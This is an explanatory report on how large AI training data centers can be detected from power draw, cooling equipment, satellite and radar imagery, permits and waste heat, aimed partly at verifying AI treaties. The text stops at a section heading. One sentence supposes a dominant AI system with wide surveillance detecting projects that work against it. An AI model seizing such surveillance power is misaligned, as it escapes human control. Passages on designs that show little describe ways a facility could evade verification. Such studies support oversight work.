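# Physical and Electromagnetic Signs That Reveal Large AI Training Facilities

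## Why does a large AI training facility leave physical traces?

A large AI training facility is a data center, or a campus of several, where tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips work together to train AI models. For weeks or months, the chips run vast amounts of text, images or other data through a model and adjust its internal numbers after each batch. This work uses electricity from power lines or on-site generators, and nearly all of that energy leaves the site as heat. The transformers, generators and cooling machinery mostly stand outdoors, beside the building or on its roof, and the owner usually has to apply for permits to install them. Analysts call a physical trace such as heat, power draw or visible equipment a signature if an outside observer can measure it.

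People look for these signatures for different reasons. Investors and local officials want to know what a company has built, and the research organization Epoch AI keeps a public database of sites partly for them, described in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Neighbors also have an interest, since IFP, a US think tank, compares a data center of 100 megawatts (MW) with about 75,000 homes. Governments may come to have a stronger reason if they agree to limit dangerous AI development and then have to check on one another, a possibility Scher and Thiergart (2024) address in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Rival states could want the same information without a treaty, because threats against secret projects deter them only if the projects can be detected. The most speculative reason is to estimate how much a dominant AI system with wide surveillance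 could detect of a project working secretly against it.

### From electricity to heat

The basic unit of a large AI training facility is the server. The DGX H100, a server sold by the American chip designer NVIDIA, holds eight of the company's H100 chips, two ordinary processors, two terabytes of memory, network cards, drives and fans. It weighs 130 kg and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW). In its planning guide for clusters of these servers, NVIDIA (2023) puts four in a rack, which comes to about 41 kW. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, NVIDIA's newer NVL72 rack holds 72 chips and uses over 100 kW in a cabinet a little over two meters tall, compared with about 10 kW for a common rack in a data center without AI.

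A chip does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. Resistance in its transistors and wiring turns the electrical energy it draws into heat. The results of the calculation leave as pulses in a cable or bits on a drive, which carry a negligible share of that energy. Engineers therefore treat a server's power draw and heat output as equal. NVIDIA, for example, lists a peak heat load of 34,804 British thermal units per hour for a server that draws 10,200 watts, and both figures describe the same amount of power.

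An AI training facility in steady operation has to expel heat about as fast as it takes in electricity, because hot equipment loses performance. NVIDIA rates its DGX H100 server for surrounding air of at most 30 °C. In most new AI data centers, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to cooling towers or chillers outside. This equipment has to be exposed to the open air. According to Epoch AI, the power density is too high for the operator to just blow warm air out of the sides of the building.

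An owner could in principle weaken all these traces by spreading the chips across many ordinary buildings. Companies generally don't, according to Patel and Nishball's *100,000 H100 Clusters* (2024), because the chips exchange partial results constantly during training, and the links between them get more expensive with distance. Cheap optical transceivers reach about 50 meters. Those that reach 500 meters to 2 km can cost two and a half times as much, and beyond 2 km the price rises more than tenfold. Companies therefore keep the chips close together, with the power lines and cooling equipment around them. But in June 2024 Patel and Nishball knew of no single building with room for a new 150 MW deployment, and a cluster of 100,000 chips generally occupied a campus of several buildings. Developers can also train one model across distant sites, with some loss of efficiency, and Scher and Thiergart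 expect this to become practical for at least some developers.

### Power terms and a reference facility

Because sites hold different chips, analysts convert each site's computing capacity to H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100 chip. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI adds up the peak speeds of all the AI chips at a site in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format it believes most leading developers use for training. It then divides the total by the H100's peak of 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The unit doesn't account for memory or networking, so two sites with the same number of H100-equivalents may not train a model equally fast.

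Power figures need more care because authors differ in what they include. IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment uses. Facility power also includes cooling, conversion losses, lighting and everything else on the site. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a PUE of 1 would mean that all the power goes to computing.

Operators usually quote PUE as an average over a period. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Sizing the substation and chillers requires the peak value, which tends to be a little higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a particular site.

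Take a facility with 100,000 H100 chips, all in DGX H100 servers. A server draws 10.2 kW and holds eight chips, so each chip accounts for 1.275 kW. Epoch AI's formula multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip and by a factor of 1.14, which covers network switches, storage and other computing equipment outside the AI servers:

IT power = 100,000 × 1.275 kW × 1.14 ≈ 145 MW

Facility power = 145 MW × 1.2 to 1.4 ≈ 174 to 204 MW

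We will call this the reference facility. It needs as much power as about 130,000 to 150,000 homes, based on IFP's rate of 75,000 homes per 100 MW. Cooling the racks with air alone would take more than 10,000 cubic meters of air per second, based on NVIDIA's planning rule of 4.4 cubic meters per minute for each kilowatt.

Epoch AI based the factor of 1.14 on expert advice and the design of a newer server, but it is approximately right for H100s too. In the example cluster in NVIDIA's guide, 127 servers draw 1.30 MW at peak and all the equipment together draws 1.44 MW, a factor of 1.11. With that factor, the reference facility would have an IT power of 142 MW, which is 3 MW less than with 1.14. This difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

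| What the figure includes | Power for 100,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|
| The chips alone, at 700 watts each | 70 MW |
| Complete servers | about 128 MW |
| Servers, network and storage (IT power) | about 145 MW |
| Whole site at a peak PUE of 1.2 | about 174 MW |
| Whole site at a peak PUE of 1.4 | about 204 MW |

Other estimates for the same 100,000 chips differ, mostly because they include different equipment. Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 130 MW covers only the servers. Patel and Nishball count 700 watts for each chip, about 575 for its share of the server, and roughly 10 percent more for network and storage. That adds up to 140 MW, though they give the total as about 150. They also put the cluster's yearly consumption at 1.59 terawatt-hours, an average of about 182 MW, which falls within the range for facility power above.

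*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties, assumes only about 1 kW per chip, or 100 MW in total. That is low for actual H100s but fits H100-equivalents on newer hardware better.

All of these figures are capacities, and a real site draws less on average. NVIDIA notes that its servers run at or near their peak continuously while they handle AI workloads, but workloads stop and equipment needs repair. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of the large sites it tracks at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. For the reference facility that would be between 105 and 163 MW, so metered consumption should be lower than an estimate based on the number of chillers.

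### The reference facility beside the largest sites

In September 2024 the largest AI data center in the world was Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It belongs to the company now called SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five largest sites at the end of November 2026, followed by one smaller site, from Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, and the reference facility. The last column is IT power divided by computing capacity.

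| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 | 0.88 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 |
| Eagle Mountain | Meta | 133 MW | 151,000 | 0.88 |
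| Reference facility | (none) | 145 MW | 100,000 | 1.45 |

Colossus 2 has nearly fifteen times the computing capacity of the reference facility but less than nine times its IT power, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. The effect is clearest at Eagle Mountain, which has one and a half times the capacity of the reference facility but needs slightly less power. Efficiency also depends on the kind of chip. New Carlisle uses more power than Abilene but has less computing capacity, because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips.

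Epoch AI derives the last column from other estimates rather than measuring it independently, because it usually doesn't know what hardware a site holds. It estimates the IT power, often from the visible cooling equipment, infers the likely chip from what the owner has been buying, and calculates the number of chips from those two estimates.

The power figures are estimates. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI says its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. For Colossus 2, that means about 890 to 1,740 MW, too wide a range to tell whether it or New Carlisle is larger. On November 6, Epoch AI still ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW.

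The largest site under construction on Epoch AI's list, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2.263 gigawatts of IT power in 2028. The 99 sites on the list together have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Their total facility power is 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice the peak demand of New York City.

This report uses 100,000 H100s as its yardstick, although the record is far higher, because a project that wants to go unnoticed doesn't need to match it. A cluster of this size was still enough to train a leading model in 2025, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The signature of a given amount of computing also shrinks over time. Scher and Thiergart cite a yearly improvement in chip performance per watt of about 1.6 times, and at that rate the power needed for 100,000 H100-equivalents would halve roughly every eighteen months. With the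 hardware in the table, that much computing already takes only 81 to 127 MW of IT power, compared with 145 MW for the reference facility.

### Detection, identification and attribution

"Finding" a secret data center can mean three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Detection means noticing that a site is unusual, identification means establishing that it is an AI data center, and attribution means establishing who uses it and for what.

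Electricity records can reveal a large facility without showing that it trains AI. A data center draws a large and nearly constant load day and night, while most commercial buildings use more power during working hours. A utility could easily pick out such a customer at 10 MW, let alone at 174 MW. But Koopmanschap and Barten list many other customers with the same profile, including smelters, paper mills, chip factories and large hospital campuses. The US government alone has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW and some single sites of up to 500 MW. A large, flat load is therefore only a reason to investigate further. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. They think it may be hard even to tell data centers from other industrial buildings, with cooling equipment the most likely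 clue.

Epoch AI's discovery of a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi shows the steps in practice. The New York Times had reported on the sites, and the researchers learned that some were in Madison County. They searched satellite images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. This was a cued search, meaning one that starts with a tip about the location. The tip in this case also included the owner's name. In a wide-area search, which scans a whole region without a tip, the researchers would have had to work out both from the images.

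It is often impossible to identify who owns or uses a data center, even when nobody is hiding the site. AI companies rent computing from cloud companies, and the contract for any one data center is often secret. A table that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2026 listed an estimated 280,000 H100-equivalents at DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, almost three times as many as at the reference facility, but no owner or user. Knowing a user's name is also not enough to determine what the chips are doing, because a site can split its capacity among several customers, or between training new models and running finished ones.

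### Three kinds of observer

How much anyone can learn from these traces depends on the information they can get. Outside researchers are limited to what they can buy or look up. Epoch AI buys high-resolution images from commercial satellite operators, uses free ones from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, and combines them with permits, company statements and news. As of early December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, so the capacity missing from its database is not necessarily hidden. It also says that the many data centers under 100 MW are harder to find and could add up to a lot of computing capacity.

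A foreign state has its own satellites, including infrared ones, and it can intercept communications, recruit informants and trace financial transactions. Scher and Thiergart add the geophysical methods that intelligence services already use to detect underground construction. None of these methods requires the observed country's consent, though that country can keep aircraft out of its airspace. Outsiders can't easily judge how small a site such a state could find. Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection threshold on a single piece of open research and acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

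An authority that holds a territory's meter and grid records is best placed to find a large training facility. It can list every large customer and ask each one to account for its load, which no satellite operator can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on this kind of access in its draft treaty, and argues that electricity data is easier to share with international inspectors than most intelligence because it is less sensitive. This works well against a company that hides from its own government. If the government itself runs the project, it controls the records, and foreign inspectors see only what it chooses to share. Scher and Thiergart have this kind of adversary in mind, which is part of why they prefer tracking AI chips from the factory onward to relying on finding secret data centers.

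## What can satellites and aircraft see of the buildings and equipment?

Outsiders without access to meter records can still buy satellite images of a site or download them for free. Most satellite images are electro-optical, which means that a sensor records reflected visible and near-infrared sunlight. They look like ordinary photographs taken from above. How much an analyst can learn from one depends mainly on its resolution, the width of ground each pixel covers. The free Sentinel-2 images have 10-meter pixels, while commercial operators such as Airbus and Vantor sell images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst, puts the price at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

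If a country allows them into its airspace, airplanes and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites because they fly lower, and they can photograph a building from the side.

### From cleared land to a finished roof

A new site first appears as a patch of bare ground, which is visible in free Sentinel-2 satellite images. A hall of 100,000 square meters, the size of one in the United Arab Emirates discussed below, fills about 1,000 pixels. Epoch AI uses these images to date when the land was cleared, when each building was started and when the roofs were completed. Sentinel-2's frequent passes help because builders work fast. Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني.. مجمع عملاق للذكاء الاصطناعي يُشيّد خلال 15 شهراً* describes a campus in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, China. In satellite images examined by Al Jazeera's open-source unit, the site was farmland and a small village in July 2025. About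 15 months later, the developer, Envision, had handed a first phase of nearly 200 MW to customers.

Bare ground looks much the same whether the developer plans a data center, a warehouse or a housing estate, but foundations reveal more. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that sharp images of an unfinished hall could show where the rows of racks will stand, and so roughly how many racks the hall will hold. The roof later blocks this view. But image sellers keep archives, and old images are easier to get than new ones, so an analyst who learns of a site years later may still be able to find images taken before the roof went on.

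A finished data hall is a very large building with a flat or gently sloping roof, often white or pale to reflect sunlight. Many warehouses also fit this description. If an analyst finds only trucks and loading areas around the edges, the building is probably a warehouse. Otherwise, the analyst has to identify the building from the equipment outside.

### Cooling units, generators and substations

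Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation, where transformers lower the voltage of power from the grid. The generators are usually diesel engines that take over if the main supply fails. Builders install all this equipment late, after the roof and walls, and recognizing it requires commercial images.

| Equipment | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | Easily confused with |
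|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Blocks with large round fans, in rows or clusters | 50 cm | Air-cooled condensers |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans on top | 30 cm or better to count the fans | Generators, if the fans are too blurred to make out |
| Backup generators | Narrow boxes without fans, evenly spaced along the hall | 50 cm | Chillers, storage containers |
| Substation | Gray lot with steel frames, transformers and cables | 50 cm | A substation that serves a neighboring site |

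The resolution needed depends on the size of the parts. A cooling tower fan 5.5 meters wide is smaller than one Sentinel-2 pixel, but it spans 11 pixels in a 50-centimeter image and 18 in a 30-centimeter one. A chiller fan one meter wide spans only two pixels at 50 centimeters, too few to separate it reliably from the fan beside it.

Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists differ on how well these clues identify AI data centers. Epoch AI says that the three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from warehouses and factories. The federation's analyst warns that even very large data centers may be too generic to identify without knowing the location beforehand. Both can be right, since the clues may be enough when analysts have a location to check but not when they search a wide area. While studying Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio,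 Epoch AI's researchers noticed new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby that nobody had pointed them to, but they were already looking at a place where companies build data centers.

### From fans to megawatts

An analyst can estimate a site's power from the size of its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity becomes heat and the owner has little reason to pay for much more cooling than the chips need. Epoch AI built its cooling model from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products and found that a unit's capacity to remove heat depends closely on features visible in images, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space.

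The analyst first decides what type of equipment the site uses, because cooling towers and air-cooled chillers need different models. The next step is to count the units and their fans and measure them. The model turns these measurements into a capacity per unit, and two formulas do the rest:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

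The cooling overhead accounts for the heat that cooling equipment removes from power supplies and lighting, as well as from the computers. Total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and facility power, and the overhead lies between 1 and the peak PUE.

Epoch AI illustrates the model with one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. An image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. From this the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document for the site gives the capacity as a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, and one such ton is 4,396 watts of heat:

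144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than one percent. With Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, the building's IT power would be 175 to 210 MW, depending on the overhead. At 30 MW per tower, the reference facility with 100,000 H100 chips would need only five to seven such towers.

Omaha is a good test of the step from fan size to cooling capacity, but not of whether the computers inside use all that capacity, since an operator may install spare towers or leave some of the floor empty. It is also one of the model's best results. Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and both estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference, such as a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. But Epoch AI had used these same reference data to help adjust the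 model after larger initial errors, so part of the agreement comes from the fitting. Based on the product specifications alone, the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

Epoch AI's estimates are generally within a factor of 1.4 of the true value in about 80 percent of cases, which would put the reference facility between roughly 104 and 203 MW.

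Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment in the first step can distort the estimate more than all of this. Epoch AI mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. These remove less heat for the same fan area because they only blow air past a coil, while a cooling tower gets rid of much of its heat by evaporating water. The Fairwater estimate was implausible enough to arouse suspicion, but if the same confusion had only doubled the estimate for an obscure site, nobody might have noticed.

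### What permits and other records add

The best protection against such errors is a second source. For the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power per building, some based on direct reports of power capacity and others on the cooling equipment or the chips. The estimates range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

In the United States, many of these second sources are permits. Backup diesel generators pollute the air when they run, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, and many local governments put the documents online. These list at least the number of planned generators and the power each one supplies. Some applications also include blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings. Owners often size the generators to carry the whole site at peak load, so their total capacity can be a reasonable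 estimate of facility power. This estimate is becoming less reliable for the largest AI data centers, because many have far less backup capacity than their peak load.

To predict when a site will reach a given size, Epoch AI needs both permits, which describe the plan, and images, which show what has been built so far. Its predictions can still be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* (2025) listed Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, as likely to pass one gigawatt of facility power by March 2026, though it called the site borderline, and Meta's Prometheus as likely to do so by May. Epoch AI's own estimates of IT power for the end of November 2026 are only 636 MW for the Microsoft site and 676 MW for Prometheus. Even with a peak PUE of 1.4, their facility power would be about 890 and 946 MW.

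Forecasts also depend on which equipment an analyst counts. According to *Colossus Илона Маска растёт на глазах* (2026), a Russian news report, the research firm SemiAnalysis follows the Colossus sites by satellite and thinks Colossus 2 could grow from 0.4 gigawatts in January to 2.4 by the end of the year, based on how fast SpaceX is installing power equipment. Epoch AI starts from cooling and estimates 1,246 MW of IT power for the end of November, which is about 1.6 gigawatts for the whole site at the typical ratio of facility to IT power it gives, 1.3. The two figures are for different dates and may not cover the same things, so they don't directly contradict each other.

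### Ajman and Colossus

The Federation of American Scientists compared images of two sites with company statements about them. The first was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the data center builder Khazna announced a project with 20 data halls of 5 MW each. On October 15, 2024, Khazna said it had "broken ground" and that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025.

The claim about breaking ground was true. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line inside it, which a sharper image from November shows was the beginning of a road. The images don't support Khazna's report on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" were complete. On April 3, builders had not finished the foundations, and there was bare earth at the eastern end. In late May and June, they were still covering the foundation layer with what look like concrete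 slabs. What appears to be the steel frame was still not quite complete on August 22, four months after the press release.

The federation's analyst allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the schedule also suggests that the company's statements about progress were unreliable. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, and Khazna had promised this one within 15. By April 2025 it was giving December 2026 as the date for the first phase alone. Images showed progress at Ajman more reliably than the company's statements did, but they were less useful for identifying the site's purpose, and it was Khazna that said the building was for AI. In May 2024, before any announcement, the only signs of development were two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, with an unrelated housing project further east.

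The second site was Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belonged to xAI, now SpaceXAI. This building was finished, and the analyst identified its parts in an image from October 2025. The main hall has a large, flat, white roof and might not stand out by itself, but the equipment around it leaves little doubt about the building's purpose. That equipment includes three substations, gas turbines, rows of backup generators and both types of cooling equipment.

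An analyst estimated the capacity of one of the substations by comparing its size with another's. The local utility had published a map that gave 8 MW for one substation and 150 MW for a second that it planned to build. The third was about as large as the second, so the analyst inferred another 150 MW. The utility's announcement of May 2025 agrees with that estimate, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the study came out after the announcement, so the estimate was not a blind prediction, and because the inference needed a published figure for a similar substation on the same site.

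Counting the turbines in the images had more practical effect. The permits available to xAI covered 15 temporary turbines. In the spring of 2025, photographs from a flight arranged to count them showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to dismantle the extra turbines, and in July it got approval for 15 permanent ones. The October satellite image shows 12 turbines. The analyst thinks a satellite image could also have exposed the violation if someone had bought one.

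Epoch AI's estimates of the power capacity of Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. That range included the published capacity of 300 MW, but it was too wide for an inspector to tell whether the site exceeded a limit of, say, 250 MW.

### Horinger, Inner Mongolia

China publishes less about its data centers than the United States does, so it is a harder test of Epoch AI's method. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied the method to a campus that Huawei, China's largest developer of AI chips, is building in Horinger. The campus is one of the largest AI data centers in China, and Huawei had already announced it, so they didn't have to search for it.

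According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing land in three zones at once in October 2023, and nearly identical three-story buildings went up in all of them. An analyst with only low-resolution images would probably have counted every building as an AI data center. Sharper images show that the roofs in the South zone are crowded with cooling towers and chillers, while those in the North zone have far less equipment. One building there has three towers and a few small chillers, and another has no cooling equipment that the researchers could make out. AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry's average power for the same space, so Cottier and Bye concluded from the sparse cooling that the North zone is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out.

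This left four buildings with dense cooling, two in the South zone and two in the West. The cooling model gave them a combined IT power capacity of 286 MW. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two rougher estimates by Epoch AI, 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators. Each of the three estimates relies on different equipment outside the buildings, so a mistake about the cooling towers would not have affected the other two.

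From the images, Epoch AI also judged that three of the four buildings were operating by August 18, 2026. One image shows what looks like condensed water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, some of the fans have colored "ghosts", which appear because the satellite records each color at a slightly different moment and the turning blades move in between. Cars were also parked in front of one building. Epoch AI expected the fourth building to start operating in December, partly because a local government office had announced its completion.

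These dates are approximate. Epoch AI lists the first building as operational on June 11, 2025, the date of the image with the moving fans. The building was already structurally complete in an image from February 24, so it may have started operating at any time in the three and a half months between. Only seven high-resolution images cover the whole project, with a gap of almost nine months after June 2025. Free images can't fill that gap because fans are too small to show up in them.

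Epoch AI's directory gives lower power figures than the cooling model, at 170 MW for the three running buildings and 216 MW for all four. Epoch AI assumes that only about 76 percent of the racks are in use, a rate reported for the wider Horinger New Area. Satellite images cannot confirm that rate for Huawei's own halls.

Cottier and Bye could not use the images to get from power to chips, so they started from estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They assumed that a chip goes into service four months after its sale and worked out which models would have filled each building. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together amount to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have taken up 11 percent of all the 910C chips by August, which they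 find plausible, though this shows only that the estimate is not impossible. Horinger shows that researchers abroad can follow a large Chinese site and estimate its power in several ways, but only Huawei knows whether the chip count is right.

### Chips and users stay out of sight

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could track and regulate computing power, argued that satellite images have limited use for this purpose. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is difficult to tell from an image how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they consume. A full data center can look exactly like a half-empty one. The federation's analyst concedes that satellite images cannot show the chips, but argues that the images can be used to verify visible equipment and construction progress independently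 and to make broad estimates of capacity.

Epoch AI has since answered part of the objection with a model that gives a usable estimate of how much power a site could consume. Actual consumption is still unknown. Signs such as vapor and moving fans show that a building is running, but not how much power it is using.

The uncertainty about chips has hardly changed, and it is large. If an analyst knew for certain that a site had 145 MW of IT power, like the reference facility, the site could hold 100,000 H100s. The same power would support about 179,000 H100-equivalents with hardware as efficient as Abilene's (0.81 kW per H100-equivalent), but only 69,000 with Huawei's chips at the rate for Horinger (about 2.1 kW). The highest figure is 2.6 times the lowest, before any error in the power estimate. Some of this uncertainty matters less for a treaty that limits the size of facilities. Since a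 site can't run more chips than it can cool, an inspector could assume the most efficient chips on the market and treat the result as a ceiling.

The user of a site can be just as hard to identify. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents for another campus in Inner Mongolia, but says only that its chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". Shared buildings are harder still. According to Globaia's *datacenter buildout*, xAI had 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100 chips in part of a building in Atlanta. Several tenants use that building, so the cooling equipment outside does not reveal xAI's share. A newspaper found the chip counts in documents filed with a local development agency.

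### Designs that show little

All of this assumes that the equipment stands in the open. Ben Cottier, the Epoch AI researcher who worked on the Horinger study, says in Epoch AI's press release that it is "hard to hide the massive chillers" that protect billions of dollars' worth of hardware. That is true of most of the sites Epoch AI tracks, but some ordinary commercial designs already show very little, even though their owners aren't trying to conceal anything.

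The most important case is the standard building of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. It has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI cannot apply its cooling model to these buildings, so it relies on other evidence, such as generators and permits. It expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack, but this forecast applies to companies that want the densest hardware. An owner who cared more about staying unnoticed could keep using the plain building with older chips or emptier racks, but would need more floor space for the same computing.

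Operators also keep other equipment indoors for practical reasons. Water-cooled chillers are generally inside, although their cooling towers are outdoors. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, substations are often housed indoors for temperature control, and substations in China are often covered too. An analyst may still spot cables or transmission towers leading to the building, unless the owner has run the cables underground. Some sites lack an expected part entirely. For example, a data center powered by a distant plant has no main generators on site.

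An analyst who uses American sites as a template could therefore overlook foreign ones, so the Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing data centers across countries and companies. Its study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and it notes that smaller data centers can occupy existing office or industrial buildings without any of the distinctive equipment around them.

### Radar images

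Electro-optical sensors need sunlight and a view free of cloud and smoke. In a rainy region, months can pass without a clear view, which is a serious problem because a campus can go from farmland to operation in 15 months. Synthetic-aperture radar (SAR) satellites work day and night because they send out their own radio pulses and record the echoes, and these signals pass through cloud.

Steel frames and metal machinery reflect radar strongly, so an analyst could compare radar images from two passes over the same place, notice a new building or heavy equipment newly placed beside it, and then buy a photograph for the next clear day. Radar images have no color and take more skill to read than photographs, so it would be difficult to tell a cooling tower from an air-cooled condenser, a distinction the cooling model depends on. Like photographs, they show only the outside of a roofed building.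 These expectations come from how radar works in general. The Federation of American Scientists lists synthetic aperture radar (SAR) among the sensors that researchers have yet to assess for tracking data centers.

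## What do waste heat and cooling water reveal?

From photographs and radar images, an analyst can estimate how much heat a site could release, but rarely how much it is releasing at the moment. The heat itself is a more direct sign, because nearly all the electricity that enters the reference facility leaves it as heat. At peak, this amounts to 174 to 204 MW, with a midpoint of 189 MW.

Fans can blow the heat away as warm air, cooling towers can carry it off in water vapor, or pumps can transfer it to a larger body of water such as a river. An operator who closes one of these three routes has to send the same heat through another. Storage doesn't help for long, because training runs last for weeks or months. A cubic meter of water that warms by 20 °C holds about 23 kilowatt-hours, so one day's heat from the reference facility would need a tank of about 195,000 cubic meters, the volume of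 78 Olympic swimming pools.

### Why satellites see only part of the heat

If the reference facility covers 10 hectares, its 189 MW of heat comes to about 1,900 watts per square meter, day and night. That is almost twice the roughly 1,000 watts per square meter delivered by the midday sun, so the site may be easy to find from orbit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared imaging "particularly promising" for detecting concealed data centers because the heat of computing hardware is hard to mask, but it doesn't estimate how large a site would have to be for this to work.

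The comparison with sunlight is misleading, though. A thermal sensor measures the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, while a data center puts most of its heat into moving air, which is nearly transparent at the wavelengths these sensors use. To shed all its heat by radiation, the reference facility would need a surface temperature of about 180 °C, and real sites are far cooler. The air leaving the cooling equipment of data centers in Phoenix, Arizona, is only 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surrounding air, according to ASU News' *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), and the wind soon dilutes it. A satellite can instead detect the warmth of the fan housings, pipes and transformers.

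Large pixels weaken even this signal. Suppose the cooling equipment covers one hectare and its surfaces are 10 °C warmer than their surroundings. A pixel 500 meters wide covers 25 hectares, so its average temperature rises by only 0.4 °C. Ten 100-meter pixels would cover the whole site, and their average would rise by 1 °C. An ordinary roof or parking lot can produce a larger difference on a sunny day. In an image with 3.5-meter pixels, the equipment would fill about 800 pixels and appear the full 10 °C warmer than its surroundings.

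| Sensor | Pixel width | Infrared band | How often it sees a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS (NASA) | About 1 km, or 500 m after processing | Long-wave | Daily |
| Landsat (US government) | 100 m | Long-wave | Every 8 days |
| ECOSTRESS (International Space Station) | About 70 m | Long-wave | Every few days, at changing hours |
| HotSat-1 (commercial) | 3.5 m | Mid-wave | Failed in 2023 |

Objects at everyday temperatures emit most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometers, in the long-wave band (about 8 to 14 micrometers). A telescope of a given size produces sharper images in the mid-wave band (3 to 5 micrometers), but daytime images in that band contain more reflected sunlight.

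Landsat is the obvious free source, but its maps can look more detailed than the measurements behind them. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of how building materials heat cities, reports that the sensor has a resolution of 100 meters and that each satellite images the same place every 16 days. Together, the Landsat satellites cover all land every eight days, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS). Users often get the data as 30-meter pixels, as Poupard, Fernandez and colleagues did for their model of cities in *High-Resolution Thermal Mapping and Simulation Scenarios for Land Cover Intervention Planning* (2026). Resampling makes the map smoother but can't recover a row of chillers that the sensor never resolved. Heavy cloud blocks the measurement entirely. USGS scientists note this limit for Landsat, and it applies to the other three sensors too.

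Night images should distinguish a training cluster from sun-heated roofs and asphalt better than day images, because the roofs and asphalt cool after sunset while the cluster keeps running. LCLUC's *Land cover modulates the relationship between ECOSTRESS land surface temperature* (2026), a summary from a NASA research program, reports that ECOSTRESS collects data at all hours of the day and night. It adds that satellites do not measure air temperature, and most of a data center's heat goes into the air.

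### The Rockdale bitcoin mine

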